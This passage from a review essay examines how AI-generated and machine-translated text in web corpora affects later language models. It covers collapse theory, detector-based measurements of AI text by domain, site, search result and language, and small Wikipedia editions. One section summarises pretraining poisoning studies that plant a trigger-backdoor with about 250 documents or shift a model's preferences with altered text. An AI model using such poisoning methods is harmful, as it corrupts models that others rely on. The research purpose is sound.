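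Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, objected that new text on the web adds to the old text rather than replacing it. They trained small language models from scratch on a collection of children's stories. In each round they either replaced the training data with stories from the latest model or added those stories to everything collected so far. Test error rose from round to round when they replaced the data, but stayed the same or fell when they added to it. Quantity alone doesn't explain the difference, because models trained on an equally large set of purely generated stories still got worse, though more slowly. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the original stories, so the experiment shows how well later models preserved a starting distribution, rather than human writing in particular.

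Gerstgrasser and colleagues also proved a version of the result for linear regression. Under replacement, every round adds the same amount of error, so the total grows without limit. Under accumulation, the data added in round *i* make up only 1/*i* of the training set at that point and contribute error in proportion to 1/*i*². The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never exceeds 1.65, so the total error stays bounded.

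If every round adds as much text as the original dataset held, the original makes up 20% of the data after five rounds and 1% after a hundred. The error stays below a fixed limit even as the share of machine text approaches 100%, which is hard to explain by share alone.

A bounded error can still be large. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) notes that accumulation can produce a worse model than training on the real data alone, and *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026) argues that preventing collapse takes more human data than earlier work implied. Part of the disagreement is over what "model collapse" means. *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (2025) counts eight definitions in the literature. Gerstgrasser and colleagues consider collapse avoided if the error stays bounded, while others call it collapse whenever some error remains that more data cannot remove.

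Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, use the stricter definition, and their theory makes the clearest case for corpus-wide share. They analyse linear regression on a mixture of real and synthetic data, in which the synthetic data follow a slightly wrong rule. If *s* is the synthetic share, then with abundant data the extra error is approximately

extra error = *s*² × mismatch

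where the mismatch measures how far the wrong rule is from the right one. The square has a simple origin. A learner that cannot tell the two kinds of data apart predicts a blend, which lies a fraction *s* of the way from the right answer to the wrong one, and squaring the error squares that fraction. Collecting more data in the same proportions does not reduce this term, so even 1% of synthetic data can stop a model from improving beyond a certain point. At low shares, though, that point is close to perfect. A share of 1% causes one ten-thousandth of the extra error that purely synthetic data would, and a share of 24% causes about 6% of it.

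Their model has no contexts, because one linear rule has to cover every input. If the same square law held separately within each context, the average extra error would be

extra error = (*w*₁*d*₁² + *w*₂*d*₂² + … + *w*ₙ*d*ₙ²) × mismatch

If machine text makes up 2% of a corpus and is spread evenly, the extra error is 0.0004 times the mismatch. If the same text is packed into 2.5% of the corpus at a density of 80%, the extra error is 0.016 times the mismatch, which is forty times as much, and all of it falls within that small part of the corpus. So even in a theory built on share, density matters a lot for a model that can tell contexts apart.

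In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) corrupted a known fraction of the pretraining tokens for actual language models and compared each model with a twin trained on clean text. Perplexity, which rises as a model's predictions get worse, increased roughly as a power of the corrupted share. A broad class of smooth models, in which errors vary gradually with the share, would give an exponent of 2, as in the formula above. The measured exponent was not a whole number, and it changed with model size and the length of training, so no single rule converts a corrupted share into a loss of quality. Halder and colleagues measured overall quality on clean text, not whether the models had learned any particular behaviour, so we can infer little from their results about what happens in one niche.

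Machine text can also improve a model. In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) trained more than 1,000 models with up to 3 billion parameters on different mixtures of web text and synthetic text. With large amounts of data, a mixture of one-third rephrased web pages and two-thirds ordinary web text reached the same loss 5 to 10 times faster than web text alone. The best share of rephrased text settled at around 30%. Synthetic textbooks, which a model had written from scratch, worked less well. A mixture with one-third textbooks overtook plain web text after about 20 billion tokens, but one with two-thirds textbooks did worse than web text alone, even though the same share of rephrased pages helped. So one can't predict from the share of machine text in a corpus whether it will help or hurt without knowing what kind of text it is. Kang and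 colleagues tested only a single round of training, so gradual damage over several generations remains possible.

The order of training can also matter. *Learning with Synthetic Data via SGD in High-Dimensional Linear Regression* (2026) proves that mixing real and synthetic data leaves an error that more data cannot remove, and that training on them in two separate stages avoids that error.

The main collapse experiments on text can't settle whether corpus-wide share or local density matters, because each used a single kind of document. In a corpus of only Wikipedia articles or only children's stories, the two are equal. The results may therefore describe a narrow context within a large corpus better than the web as a whole. *Position: the Stochastic Parrot in the Coal Mine* (2026) accordingly warns that generated content can more easily overwhelm low-resource languages, for which little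 human text exists.

### A few hundred documents

Overall quality is only one way to measure the influence of machine text. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) asked how many documents a model needs to learn one specific association. They added 100, 250 or 500 altered documents to ordinary pretraining text. In each one, meaningless text followed a rare cue. After training, they tested whether the models produced meaningless text after the cue.

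The models had 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The standard amount of training text was 20 tokens per parameter, a common estimate of the best ratio for a given computing budget. Larger models therefore trained on a larger amount of ordinary text, and the corpora ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens.

Models of every size learned the association from 250 altered documents, but none learned it from 100. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the 13-billion-parameter model, so the share fell about twentyfold with little change in the effect. Souly and colleagues found the same pattern with a different association, in which a cue made the model switch from English to German. They varied the share of altered examples from 0.1% to 5%, and success depended mainly on the number of altered examples the model had trained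 on.

The frequency threshold that Gu and colleagues found for biographies cannot explain these results. Souly and colleagues also trained the 600-million-parameter model on half and on double the standard amount of text. In the shorter run, the model saw 100 altered documents in 6 billion tokens, or about 17 per billion, and did not learn the association. In the longer run, it saw 250 in 24 billion tokens, or about 10 per billion, and did learn it. The model learned the association only in the run with more altered documents, even though they were less frequent there, as one would expect if the count matters.

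### Many facts and one association

A model learned nothing from 3,000 appearances of a biography, while 250 documents were enough for the association, probably mainly because the biographies contained more to learn. Each biography needs its own storage, and knowing where one person was born doesn't help to predict another's birthplace. The association between a cue and meaningless text is a single rule, repeated in every altered document. It takes up so little capacity that it hardly has to compete with the rest of the corpus. Souly and colleagues tested only a narrow set of simple behaviours and leave open whether more complex ones would require more examples.

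Model size accounts for some of the remaining difference. Gu and colleagues mostly tested small models and kept the amount of training text fixed when they compared sizes, while Souly and colleagues mostly increased the model and the corpus together. Gu and colleagues fitted a law in which the lowest frequency at which a model learns a fact is proportional to 1/*M*¹·¹⁵, where *M* is model size. If the corpus grows in proportion to *M*, the number of appearances needed is proportional to *M* × 1/*M*¹·¹⁵, or 1/*M*⁰·¹⁵, which falls by only a little over a third between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. A nearly constant count is therefore roughly what we would expect from the capacity argument when models and corpora grow at the same rate. This calculation applies a law for biographies to a very different kind of learning, so it shows only that the two sets of results are compatible across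 model sizes.

Developers often train a model on far more than 20 tokens per parameter, enlarging the corpus while the model stays the same size. If the effect of a fixed number of documents depends on their share of the corpus, it should shrink as the corpus grows, but if it depends on their count, it should stay the same.

In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) tested this with models of 1 billion and 8 billion parameters. They inserted book passages, biographies, chats and test questions into corpora of 100 billion and 500 billion tokens, repeating each text up to 256 times. For the same number of copies, the 8-billion-parameter model memorised nearly every kind of text less well when trained on the larger corpus. It also needed fewer copies to memorise a text than the 1-billion-parameter model, which agrees with the capacity argument.

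Timing also mattered. When the inserted texts appeared only in the first quarter of training, the finished model had not memorised them. When they appeared only in the last quarter, it memorised more than when they were spread throughout. A document count leaves out both the amount of other text and when in training the documents appear.

The same experiment is a problem for the strictest form of the density argument. Wei and colleagues removed matching documents from the rest of the corpus before inserting their texts. The opening of an invented biography therefore matched almost nothing but the inserted copies, whether the corpus had 100 billion tokens or 500 billion. Local density was close to 100% in both cases, yet the model memorised less from the larger corpus. The shrinkage formula from the previous section gives this result only if *k* grows with the corpus.

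Souly and colleagues saw no comparable weakening, although they trained their 600-million- and 2-billion-parameter models on corpora that varied fourfold in size. Their test may have been too easy to pass. They considered the association learned if the cue raised the perplexity of the output by more than 50 points. With 250 documents the rise exceeded 200 in every model, so a model could have learned the association less firmly and still passed. The rarity of the cue may also have protected the association. Ordinary text almost never contains the cue, so a model has little chance to learn what else might follow it, whereas the phrases of a biography are common. Any such protection was incomplete, because further training on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching association.

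### Separating count from density

An effect from 0.00016% of the training tokens is strong evidence that corpus-wide share does not determine whether a model learns this kind of association. It is not evidence against local density, because the cue was so rare that it appeared almost only in the altered documents. If the context is defined as the text that follows the cue, its local density was close to 100% in every run, whatever the size of the corpus. The density and count accounts both predict that any model with enough examples to recognise the context will produce meaningless text there. The failure with 100 documents shows that high density has an effect only with a minimum number of examples, which even the simplest version of the shrinkage formula implies.

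To separate the two, a researcher would also have to put the same cue into unaltered documents. The table shows such a design for a hypothetical corpus of 100 million documents.

| Altered documents with the cue | Unaltered documents with the cue | Local density after the cue | Altered share of the corpus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 0 | 100% | 0.00025% |
| 250 | 250 | 50% | 0.00025% |
| 250 | 2,250 | 10% | 0.00025% |
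| 250 | 24,750 | 1% | 0.00025% |

The effect should be the same in every row if it depends on the document count or the corpus-wide share. If it depends on density, it should weaken from row to row, because ordinary text becomes an increasingly likely continuation of the cue. However, *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) reports that adding clean examples of the same kind during fine-tuning can make a model show an unwanted trait more often.

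Studies on more ordinary subjects often vary corpus-wide share, document count and density within the topic together. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) describes models whose pretraining text included discussions altered to favour one of two entities. In a model with 65 million parameters, the preference for that entity rose by 3.0 percentage points when altered text made up 0.001% of tokens, by 9.5 points at 0.01%, and by 18.6 points at 0.1%. Each tenfold increase in the share therefore produced only two to three times the shift. But it also meant about ten times as many altered passages and a higher density of them among all the passages about the two entities, so all three accounts predict that the shift should grow.

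Most AI-generated text on the web is more like these discussions than like the documents with a rare cue. People and models both write mortgage guides, for example, and no single word reliably shows which of them wrote one. If 250 AI-generated guides are mixed with 100,000 human-written ones, their local density is about 0.25%, and the results of Souly and colleagues give no reason to expect that a later model would imitate them. But if 250 AI-generated pages all describe a mortgage product that doesn't exist, those pages are the only text that follows its name, just as the altered documents supplied nearly all the text that followed the cue.

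## AI text on commercial websites and in search results

The 80% local density in the earlier mortgage example was invented. Measurements of the real web show that AI-generated text is much more common on some kinds of site than on others, and that a single owner can publish tens of thousands of AI-written articles on one narrow subject. But most published breakdowns use categories far broader than a topic.

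### Domain type and link position

Visokay and colleagues found that 29.5% of pages on .com addresses contained AI-generated text in August 2026, compared with 5.8% on .gov addresses. They also grouped websites into tiers by how central they are, meaning how many other well-linked sites link to them. The share was 11.6% in the most central tier, which includes WordPress.org, the Internet Archive and the European Union. It was 27.5% in the least central tier, which consists mostly of small businesses, local organisations and personal sites.

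Language, page length and link position explain only a small part of the difference between domain types. Giving every type the same mix of all three narrowed the gap between .com and .gov from 23.6 to 18.9 percentage points. The adjusted figure for .gov relies heavily on predictions, because government sites have few pages of some kinds.

Those estimates cover all languages. Among English pages, Pew Research Center found signs of AI authorship on around 10% of .com pages in 2026 and about 1% of .edu and .gov pages. The tenfold gap is imprecise because Pew's samples from that year contained only 669 .gov pages, of which the detector flagged about five, but the gap runs in the same direction in both studies.

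None of these groups is a topic. The .com category includes banks, newspapers, recipe blogs and tyre shops, so we can learn little about any one subject from its average.

### Websites written mostly by AI

A single website is a much narrower group than a domain type, and many sites cover only one subject. In *DeGenTWeb*, He and Govindan (2026) looked for AI-dominated sites, whose informational prose is mostly AI-generated with little human input.

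They used Binoculars, the detector based on predictability. They found it unreliable on single pages, so they selected pages carefully and judged each site on many pages together:

1. A program extracts the main text of each page and keeps English pages with at least 200 tokens.
2. It discards lists and other text that isn't prose, and pages that mostly repeat text from elsewhere on the site.
3. Binoculars scores 15 of the remaining pages.
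4. The program summarises the 15 scores as nine numbers, the deciles, which mark the points 10%, 20% and so on up the ranking.
5. A simple linear classifier uses those nine numbers to decide whether the site is AI-dominated.

If the same person or model wrote most of a site, the detector's correct judgments eventually outnumber its mistakes.

The researchers tested the method on sites of known origin. They used 10,000 sites archived in 2014 as examples of human writing. To produce AI-generated examples, they had language models summarise the pages of 1,172 such sites and then write new pages from the summaries alone. They also built 84 sites with the AI tools of two commercial website builders, Wix and B12. They repeated the test 30 times with different random splits of the data. In 90% of trials, the method wrongly flagged no more than 0.12% of the human sites and missed no more than 1.5%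 of the AI-rewritten sites. With one page per site instead of 15, those limits rose to 0.70% and 15.2%.

The method also flagged fewer than 1% of sites where a model had only polished human-written text. Its results therefore describe a narrower category than the web-wide figures from Visokay and colleagues, which include AI-edited pages.

Of 117,069 sites that Common Crawl archived between 2020 and July 2026, 7.3% were AI-dominated. The share rose from 2.0% among sites first archived in the second half of 2022 to 25.0% among those first archived in the first half of 2025, then fell to 20.9% among those first archived between January and July 2026. The last group has only 2,839 sites, but its sampling error is about 1.5 percentage points either way, so the fall probably isn't due to chance alone.

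More likely, the detector fails on text from newer models. In September 2026, after Wix had overhauled its website builder, He and Govindan generated 67 new sites with it, and their method flagged none. They also made seven sites with each of nine newer models.

| Test sites | AI-dominated sites missed |
|---|---|
| Rewritten by eight older models | 1.5% |
| Wix builder, 2025 | 2.2% |
| B12 builder, 2025 | 2.6% |
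| Wix builder, September 2026 | 100% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 5.5, Kimi K3 | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 86% |
| MiniMax M2.5, GLM-5, DeepSeek V3.2 | 0% to 29% |

The commercial detector Pangram did much better, correctly classifying all 1,320 pages in a small trial, half from the new Wix sites and half from 2014. Running it on 100,000 sites would have cost over $100,000, compared with about $300 for Binoculars.

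He and Govindan therefore treat their percentages as lower bounds. The bounds apply only to sites with at least 15 suitable pages, about 9% of the 1.3 million sites they sampled, so they don't cover small sites such as a plumber's five-page website.

In the Common Crawl sample, 79.6% of AI-dominated sites had a clear financial incentive to attract visitors, compared with 59.9% of other sites. About 12% of sites built around affiliate links (which pay the site when a reader buys something) were AI-dominated, as were about 10% of editorial sites and only 1% of personal and organisational sites. These three figures are rough estimates, made by scaling up the study's category counts to all the classified sites, including those from a separate set of search results. The sample goes back to 2020, so the current figures are probably higher.

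### Narrow subjects flooded by one owner

The clearest case of AI text flooding a subject is a group of 18 AI-dominated sites, which He and Govindan identified by the shared advertising account number in their code. The same payee therefore receives the revenue from all of them. Each site covers one narrow keyword, such as eggs, and attributes every article to one fictitious author with an AI-generated portrait. The sites have between 8,358 and 26,316 posts each, and more than 290,000 in all.

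Those posts would barely change the share of AI text in a whole corpus. Visokay and colleagues counted 1.59 billion pages with enough text to analyse in an average Common Crawl snapshot, so all 290,000 posts would make up less than 0.02% of a snapshot. But the average site in the group has about 16,000 posts. If a corpus contained all 16,000 and 4,000 human-written pages on the same keyword, the local density would be 80%. With 144,000 human-written pages, it would be 10%. He and Govindan did not count the competing human-written pages, so the true density for eggs is unknown.

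Sites with one owner probably share models and instructions. If so, their stock phrases and mistakes would recur more regularly than those of 18 unrelated sites. A later model could still learn to tell the group's pages from other writing about eggs by their layout and wording, and the posts would then have less effect on its answers to ordinary questions about eggs.

Quality filters might not keep such sites out of a training corpus. Every site that He and Govindan classified had 15 pages that passed a relaxed version of the filter used to build Dolma, an open training corpus.

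Another group of 32 sites shares the same source code, and each site covers one topic, such as jewellery or science. They carry no advertisements but link to other sites in a Russian network, whose customers pay for links that raise their position in search results.

AI-generated text on a subject can also increase without any new websites, because established sites begin to publish it. He and Govindan examined 34,172 sites with dated pages from before and after ChatGPT's release. On 14.0% of them, the later pages scored as markedly more machine-like than the earlier ones. When the researchers shuffled the dates at random, only about 1% of sites showed the same pattern. One site about employee benefits kept the same author name and topics throughout, but its later posts are shorter and more formulaic.

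### Bing and Google results

Search results could contain more or less AI-generated text than the web as a whole. He and Govindan ran 10,000 how-to queries on Bing between February and August 2025, using article titles from the instruction site wikiHow. They could classify 18,169 of the sites in the top 20 results, and 13.6% of those were AI-dominated. At least one such site appeared in the top 10 for 43.8% of queries and in the top 20 for 63.5%. *Did I Just Browse A Website Written by LLMs?* (He, Govindan and Madhyastha, 2025), a forerunner of the study, had found a share of about 10% from 2,000 queries.

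AI-dominated sites appeared an average of 6.1 times each, making up about 15,000 of some 200,000 results. That is 7.5%, much less than the 63.5% figure might suggest. The true number is probably higher, because the researchers could not classify most of the sites in the results. Bing hardly seemed to penalise AI-dominated sites, whose median position was 12, compared with 11 for the rest.

Two-thirds of the AI-dominated sites in the search results existed before 2023, and a third of those had previously been empty or dormant. Among sites that were active throughout 2020 to 2022, those now dominated by AI have added pages 2.3 times as fast since ChatGPT's release as before it, while the others have added them at 0.7 times their earlier rate. If both trends hold within a subject, the share of AI text on that subject rises because AI-dominated sites are growing faster and other sites are growing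 more slowly.

For *How Does AI-Generated Content Perform in Search and Answer Engines?*, the firm Graphite collected the first two pages of Google results for 31,493 search terms in June 2025 and kept the English articles and listicles. A detector from the company Surfer classified 14% of them as mostly AI-generated and 86% as mostly human-written. The AI-generated share was 7% among articles in first place. When an AI-generated and a human-written page appeared for the same search term, the human-written one tended to rank higher.

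The 14% may be too high or too low. Graphite measured a false-positive rate of 4.2% for the detector and a miss rate of 0.6%. Correcting for both lowers the estimate to about 10%. But Graphite measured the miss rate on articles it generated with GPT-4o, according to Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* (2025), and the detector may miss more text from other models. Researchers told Axios that today's tools can't produce a definitive count of AI-made content.

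Graphite concludes that AI-generated content does not perform well in search, partly on the evidence that AI-generated articles make up around half of new articles but only 14% of those in Google's results. This comparison is weak because search results include many articles from before ChatGPT's release, which would keep the AI-generated share low even if Google treated AI-generated and human-written articles equally. A fair test would compare articles published at the same time. The differences in ranking are better evidence, though they could also reflect the age or reputation of the websites.

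The firm has a commercial interest in the result. It calls itself a growth agency and helps companies attract visitors from search engines and chatbots, so a client who believed that cheap automated articles worked just as well would have less reason to hire it. The study also suggests that AI drafts with heavy human editing may be more effective, although it didn't test them. But the firm describes its methods, invites contradictory data, and has since published much higher figures for chatbots. Its 14% is plausible as a rough estimate for Google's results in mid-2025, but its explanation for the number needs independent support.

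The similarity between 13.6% and 14% doesn't mean the two studies confirm each other, because one counts websites in Bing's results for how-to questions and the other counts articles in Google's results for commercially useful search terms.

### Pages that chatbots cite

In *RAG Collapse*, Druck and Smith (2026), who both work at Graphite, collected the web pages ChatGPT cited when it used its search tool to answer about 1,000 questions. The detector GPTZero classified 38.9% of the cited pages as wholly or partly AI-generated in January 2026 and 42.7% in June.

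Most of their questions involve comparing products, businesses or places, such as finding the best restaurants in San Francisco, and marketers have a strong incentive to publish pages that answer them. The share rose from 41.1% to 45.8% for these questions, and from 20.6% to 27.5% for more general ones, such as how to improve one's personal branding.

*Synthetic Sources?* (Allaham and Diakopoulos, 2026), an academic audit, found much less AI-generated text in the pages chatbots cite on public affairs. The researchers asked four chatbots 712 questions about politics, health and the environment. Of the cited pages they could read, Pangram classified about 16% as AI-generated. The rate was 27.8% for Microsoft's Copilot, 14.7% for Google's Gemini, 9.4% for Perplexity and 7.3% for ChatGPT.

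ChatGPT's two figures, 7.3% and 38.9%, differ for several reasons. The lower figure treats pages the researchers couldn't read as not AI-generated, and excludes pages that Pangram rated only "possibly" AI. Pangram also missed 31% of articles from websites that journalists had identified as producing AI-generated news. But the difference in subject probably matters most. Official bodies, journals and Wikipedia write at length about vaccines and tariffs, and such sources were prominent among the audit's citations. By contrast, many of the pages about the best project-management software come from companies with something to sell.

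A chatbot can cite pages that were not in its training data. In retrieval, a program fetches pages while the chatbot is answering and adds their text to the prompt, without changing the model's weights. A high share of citations to AI-generated pages therefore shows that such text influences current answers, but it doesn't directly measure how much of any training corpus is AI-generated.

Retrieval can narrow a model's answers without any training. Druck and Smith simulated this by having models turn their own answers into web articles and giving those articles back to them as sources. In 79.6% of 1,528 simulations, a model eventually gave essentially the same answer every time it was asked. In one version, replacing a single source with a model-written one produced this result for 22.8% of comparison questions. Such answers could affect a later model's training only if someone published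 them and a developer collected the pages.

### Newspapers and the search for topic-level figures

The most detailed breakdown by subject comes from a study of newspapers, *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (Russell, Karpinska and colleagues, 2025). The researchers ran Pangram on 186,507 articles that 1,528 American newspapers published online between June and September 2025. Pangram flagged 9.1% of the articles, 5.2% as AI-generated and the rest as a mixture of human and AI writing.

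A language model sorted the articles into 19 subjects, agreeing with human readers 77% of the time. Weather had the highest average AI likelihood, at 27.7%, followed by science and technology at 16.1% and health at 11.7%. War and conflict had the lowest rate reported, at 4.3%.

A newspaper's owner mattered at least as much as an article's subject. More than 15% of articles from the chains Boone Newsmedia and CherryRoad Media showed AI use, against less than 1% from Hearst. Densities were highest for particular subjects within particular chains. Pangram flagged 81% of weather reports from Advance Publications and 67.7% of Boone's science and technology articles. For Advance weather reports, the relevant density would be 81% if a later model could recognise them by their style, but about 28% if it treated all newspaper weather reports alike.

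The rate of AI use was 1.7% at newspapers with a circulation above 100,000 and 9.3% at smaller ones. In the *New York Times*, *Washington Post* and *Wall Street Journal*, opinion pieces were 6.4 times as likely as news articles to be flagged for AI use, mostly because of guest contributors.

Russell and colleagues also checked facts in 100 articles that Pangram had labelled AI-generated and 100 that it had labelled human-written. They found at least one made-up claim in 41 of the AI-labelled articles and 5 of the human-labelled ones. Only 7 of 200 flagged articles they inspected disclosed the use of AI, so corpus builders can't rely on disclosures to find AI-generated articles.

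Two of the search and chatbot studies also divide their results by subject, but none of the three sets of subject categories is narrow enough to isolate a niche.

| Study | Text measured | Lowest subject | Highest subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graphite | Articles in Google results | Food, 4.5% | Productivity, 14.1% |
| Allaham and Diakopoulos | Pages cited by four chatbots | Politics, 11.1% | Health, 16.3% |
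| Russell and colleagues | American newspaper articles | War and conflict, 4.3% | Weather, 27.7% |

The percentages aren't comparable between rows. Graphite counts only articles that its detector rates as more than 90% AI-generated, whereas the newspaper figures include mixed articles. The chatbot figures are also too low, because their denominators include pages the researchers couldn't read. The choice of group matters a lot too. Food, for example, has the lowest share in Google's results, yet one owner has published thousands of AI-written posts about eggs.

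No published study appears to have measured local density topic by topic, either across the English-language web or in a training corpus. General samples are too small. If a niche accounts for one page in 10,000, Pew's 10,000 pages from each snapshot would contain about one page from it, and the roughly 72,000 that Visokay and colleagues took would contain about seven. Estimating the niche's density to within 10 percentage points takes about 100 pages from it, which would require a random sample of about a million. Searching the archive for pages on chosen subjects would take less work. Researchers could then run the detector on pre-2022 pages about the same subjects to measure how often it wrongly flags human writing in each.

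## Machine-translated and AI-generated text in small languages

A language is much easier for a model to recognize than a topic such as eggs or mortgages. A few words of Welsh or Greenlandic identify the language of a prompt, so even a small model can separate pages in that language from the rest of its training text. Small languages also have so little human writing that a few thousand machine-translated pages can make up most of the text in one of them.

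*Position: the Stochastic Parrot in the Coal Mine* notes that models often handle small languages using patterns learned from larger ones. A later model can learn facts about football, or the habit of ending every article with a summary, from English pages, but it can learn Greenlandic word endings only from Greenlandic text. The share of machine-translated or AI-generated text in a small language should therefore matter most for grammar, spelling and idiom.

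### Translations on the web before ChatGPT

Thompson, Dhaliwal and colleagues (2024), in *A Shocking Amount of the Web is Machine Translated*, made the first large measurement of machine translation on the web. They counted how many languages each sentence appeared in and checked whether the translations got worse as that number rose, rather than trying to detect machine translation sentence by sentence.

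Thompson and colleagues started from ccMatrix, a collection of sentence pairs from 32 Common Crawl snapshots from December 2017 to February 2020. Its makers had used a neural network to turn each sentence into a list of numbers, then paired sentences in different languages whose numbers were close. Thompson and colleagues joined these pairs into larger groups. If an English sentence matched both a Spanish and a Portuguese one, all three went into the same group. The groups contained 6.4 billion unique sentences in 90 languages.

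Of these sentences, 57.1% belonged to groups of translations in three or more languages. The collection included only sentences that had a translation, so this figure is not a share of all text on the web. In the underlying snapshots, 9.4% of English sentences and 17.5% of French sentences had a translation, counting both originals and translations.

A sentence in one of the ten smallest languages appeared in 8.6 languages on average, compared with 4.0 for the ten largest. Sentences that appeared in more languages also had worse translations. A program that rates translation quality gave an average score of 74.5 to sentences in two languages and 68.3 to those in eight or more. Thompson and colleagues conclude that machines produced most of the translated text in smaller languages, and that machine translation makes up a large fraction of all web text in those languages.

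The second conclusion is less secure. The researchers had total sentence counts for only the 54 largest languages, so they could not calculate a share for the other 36. The quality ratings covered only English, German, French, Japanese and Chinese. The network behind ccMatrix also gives machine translations higher matching scores than human ones, so the collection may contain too many machine translations. Some separate evidence does support the conclusion. The makers of ParaCrawl, another collection of translated text, told the researchers that simple rules for spotting common translation plug-ins remove most of the text ParaCrawl gathers in small languages that popular translation systems support.

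The translated pages also covered an unrepresentative mix of subjects. Linguists sorted 10,000 English sentences by topic. They classed 22.5% of the sentences with a single translation as conversation and opinion, compared with 40.1% of those that appeared in eight or more languages. The researchers looked up 100 sentences from the
 second group and found that most came from articles that took little effort or expertise to write, such as advice for people who have just bought a boat. They suspect that publishers write such articles in English and translate them in bulk to earn advertising revenue. Within a small language, machine-translated text is therefore probably more common in generic advice than in local news.

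The snapshots that Thompson and colleagues analyzed all predate ChatGPT, and much of the translation in them came from systems that were poor by today's standards. The researchers knew of no newer public corpus that would allow the same analysis. More recent evidence comes mostly from Wikipedia.

### Small Wikipedia editions

Wikipedia can supply an unusually large part of a small language's training text. *How AI and Wikipedia have sent vulnerable languages into a doom spiral* (MIT Technology Review, September 2025) cites a 2020 estimate that Wikipedia made up more than half of the training data for models that translate Malagasy, Yoruba and Shona. In 2022, a German research team found that Wikipedia was the only easily accessible online source for 27 languages.

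Volunteers on four African-language editions of Wikipedia told the magazine that 40% to 60% of their articles were uncorrected machine translations. The magazine also audited the edition in Inuktitut, an Indigenous language of Canada, and estimated that more than two-thirds of the pages longer than several sentences contained some machine-translated text. These figures are shares of articles and pages, not of words. If Wikipedia supplied half of a language's training text, and half of that was uncorrected machine translation, Wikipedia alone would produce a local density of 25%.

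*Wikipedia in the Era of LLMs* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) estimates that language models have had an impact of about 1% on articles in certain categories, far lower than these figures. The estimate is of language models' influence, so it doesn't cover the older machine translations that fill some small editions.

The Greenlandic Wikipedia had so few human contributors that Wikimedia's Language Committee closed it in September 2025. Greenlandic has roughly 60,000 speakers, but only one or two had contributed in two decades, according to Meta-Wiki's *Closure of Greenlandic Wikipedia* (2025). Most articles were short or unintelligible, and translation tools had often produced nonsense. One administrator with academic training in the language had to find and delete it. The committee cited the risk of harm to the Greenlandic language. Closing the edition doesn't remove the copies already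 in web archives and training corpora.

Tatariya, Kulmizev and colleagues (2024), in *How Good is Your Wikipedia?*, audited all the non-English Wikipedias with filters that corpus builders normally use on messy web pages. One filter deleted characters from scripts that don't belong to the language, such as Latin letters in Cherokee articles. Another removed exact duplicates. A third removed near-duplicates, such as articles on different regions that differ only in names and numbers. Together the filters removed 29% of the articles but only 12% of the characters.

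Nearly all the removed articles were near-duplicates, concentrated in Wikipedia editions written largely by bots, programs that fill in sentence templates from a database. An earlier study estimated that bots wrote 99% of the articles in Cebuano, a Philippine language with an edition of 6.1 million articles, and 68% of those in Swedish. A later language model can learn the fixed sentences in these articles the same way it learns from machine text, although the articles are not machine text in the strict sense.

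The filters are much worse at catching machine translation. They can detect an article copied untranslated from English into the Assamese edition, because it is in the wrong script, but they miss a bad translation in the right script. The audit therefore doesn't confirm or refute the volunteers' figure of 40% to 60%, but it does show why article counts can mislead. The Yoruba edition lost almost 60% of its 33,819 articles as exact duplicates, many of which contained only the Yoruba word for "reference".

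Tatariya and colleagues sorted the editions into four quality tiers by how much of each survived filtering. Size was a poor guide to quality. The top tier included 113 editions in the languages with the fewest resources, while Swedish and Vietnamese fell into the third tier and Cebuano into the fourth. The researchers take the quality of the small editions as a sign of committed moderators. A few attentive editors can keep a small edition clean, even though small languages are easy to flood with machine text.

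They then tested whether the removed text had been of any use for training:

- **One language at a time.** They trained small models on the full or the filtered edition in 50 languages and tested them on sorting texts by topic. Most scores moved by less than 5 points. Cebuano improved by 12%, but Acehnese, an Indonesian language whose edition had only 13,000 articles to begin with, fell by 12 points.
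- **Adding a language to an existing multilingual model.** Most editions below the top tier now benefited from filtering, and Acehnese gained 8 points.
- **A hundred languages together.** Filtering made little difference, and on one of the two tests it lowered most scores very slightly.

The reversal for Acehnese suggests that poor text helps a model that has almost nothing else to learn from, but hurts one that can draw on other languages. The tests measured how well models classify text or answer reading questions, not whether the Cebuano a model writes would resemble bot-written text.

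### Lower figures for AI-generated text outside English

Web-wide estimates seem to contradict the idea that small languages are most affected. In August 2026, Visokay and colleagues found AI-generated text on 32.8% of English-only pages and 17.0% of pages with no English. The gap had grown from less than 1 percentage point in February 2023 to almost 16. Adjusting for page length, domain type and link position hardly changed the gap.

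The 17.0% figure pools every language other than English, so it mostly reflects the largest ones. If a language that made up one in a thousand of those pages went from having no AI-generated text to being entirely AI-generated, the pooled figure would rise by 0.1 points. The figure's credible interval, from 15.4% to 18.4%, is thirty times as wide as that change.

Open Pangram is also much less reliable outside English. It caught 36.3% of the AI-generated texts in a multilingual benchmark, compared with about 72% in English. The benchmark covers languages such as Chinese, German and Russian, and its AI-generated texts come from 2023-era models. More than half of the non-English pages in the sample (55.5%) are in languages that none of the test sets include. Visokay and colleagues warn against applying the pooled rate to any single language. To see why, suppose the detector never flags human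 text and flags 6.2% of a language's pages. The true share of AI-generated pages is 17% if the detector catches 36.3% of them, 31% if it catches 20%, and 9% if it catches 70%.

The study by Visokay and colleagues wasn't designed to find machine translation. It treats pages from before 2022 as human-written, so a page machine-translated in 2019 counts as human text, whether or not the detector flags it. In a language whose web pages were already mostly machine-translated by 2022, the estimated share of AI-generated text could be low even if the share of machine-produced text was very high.

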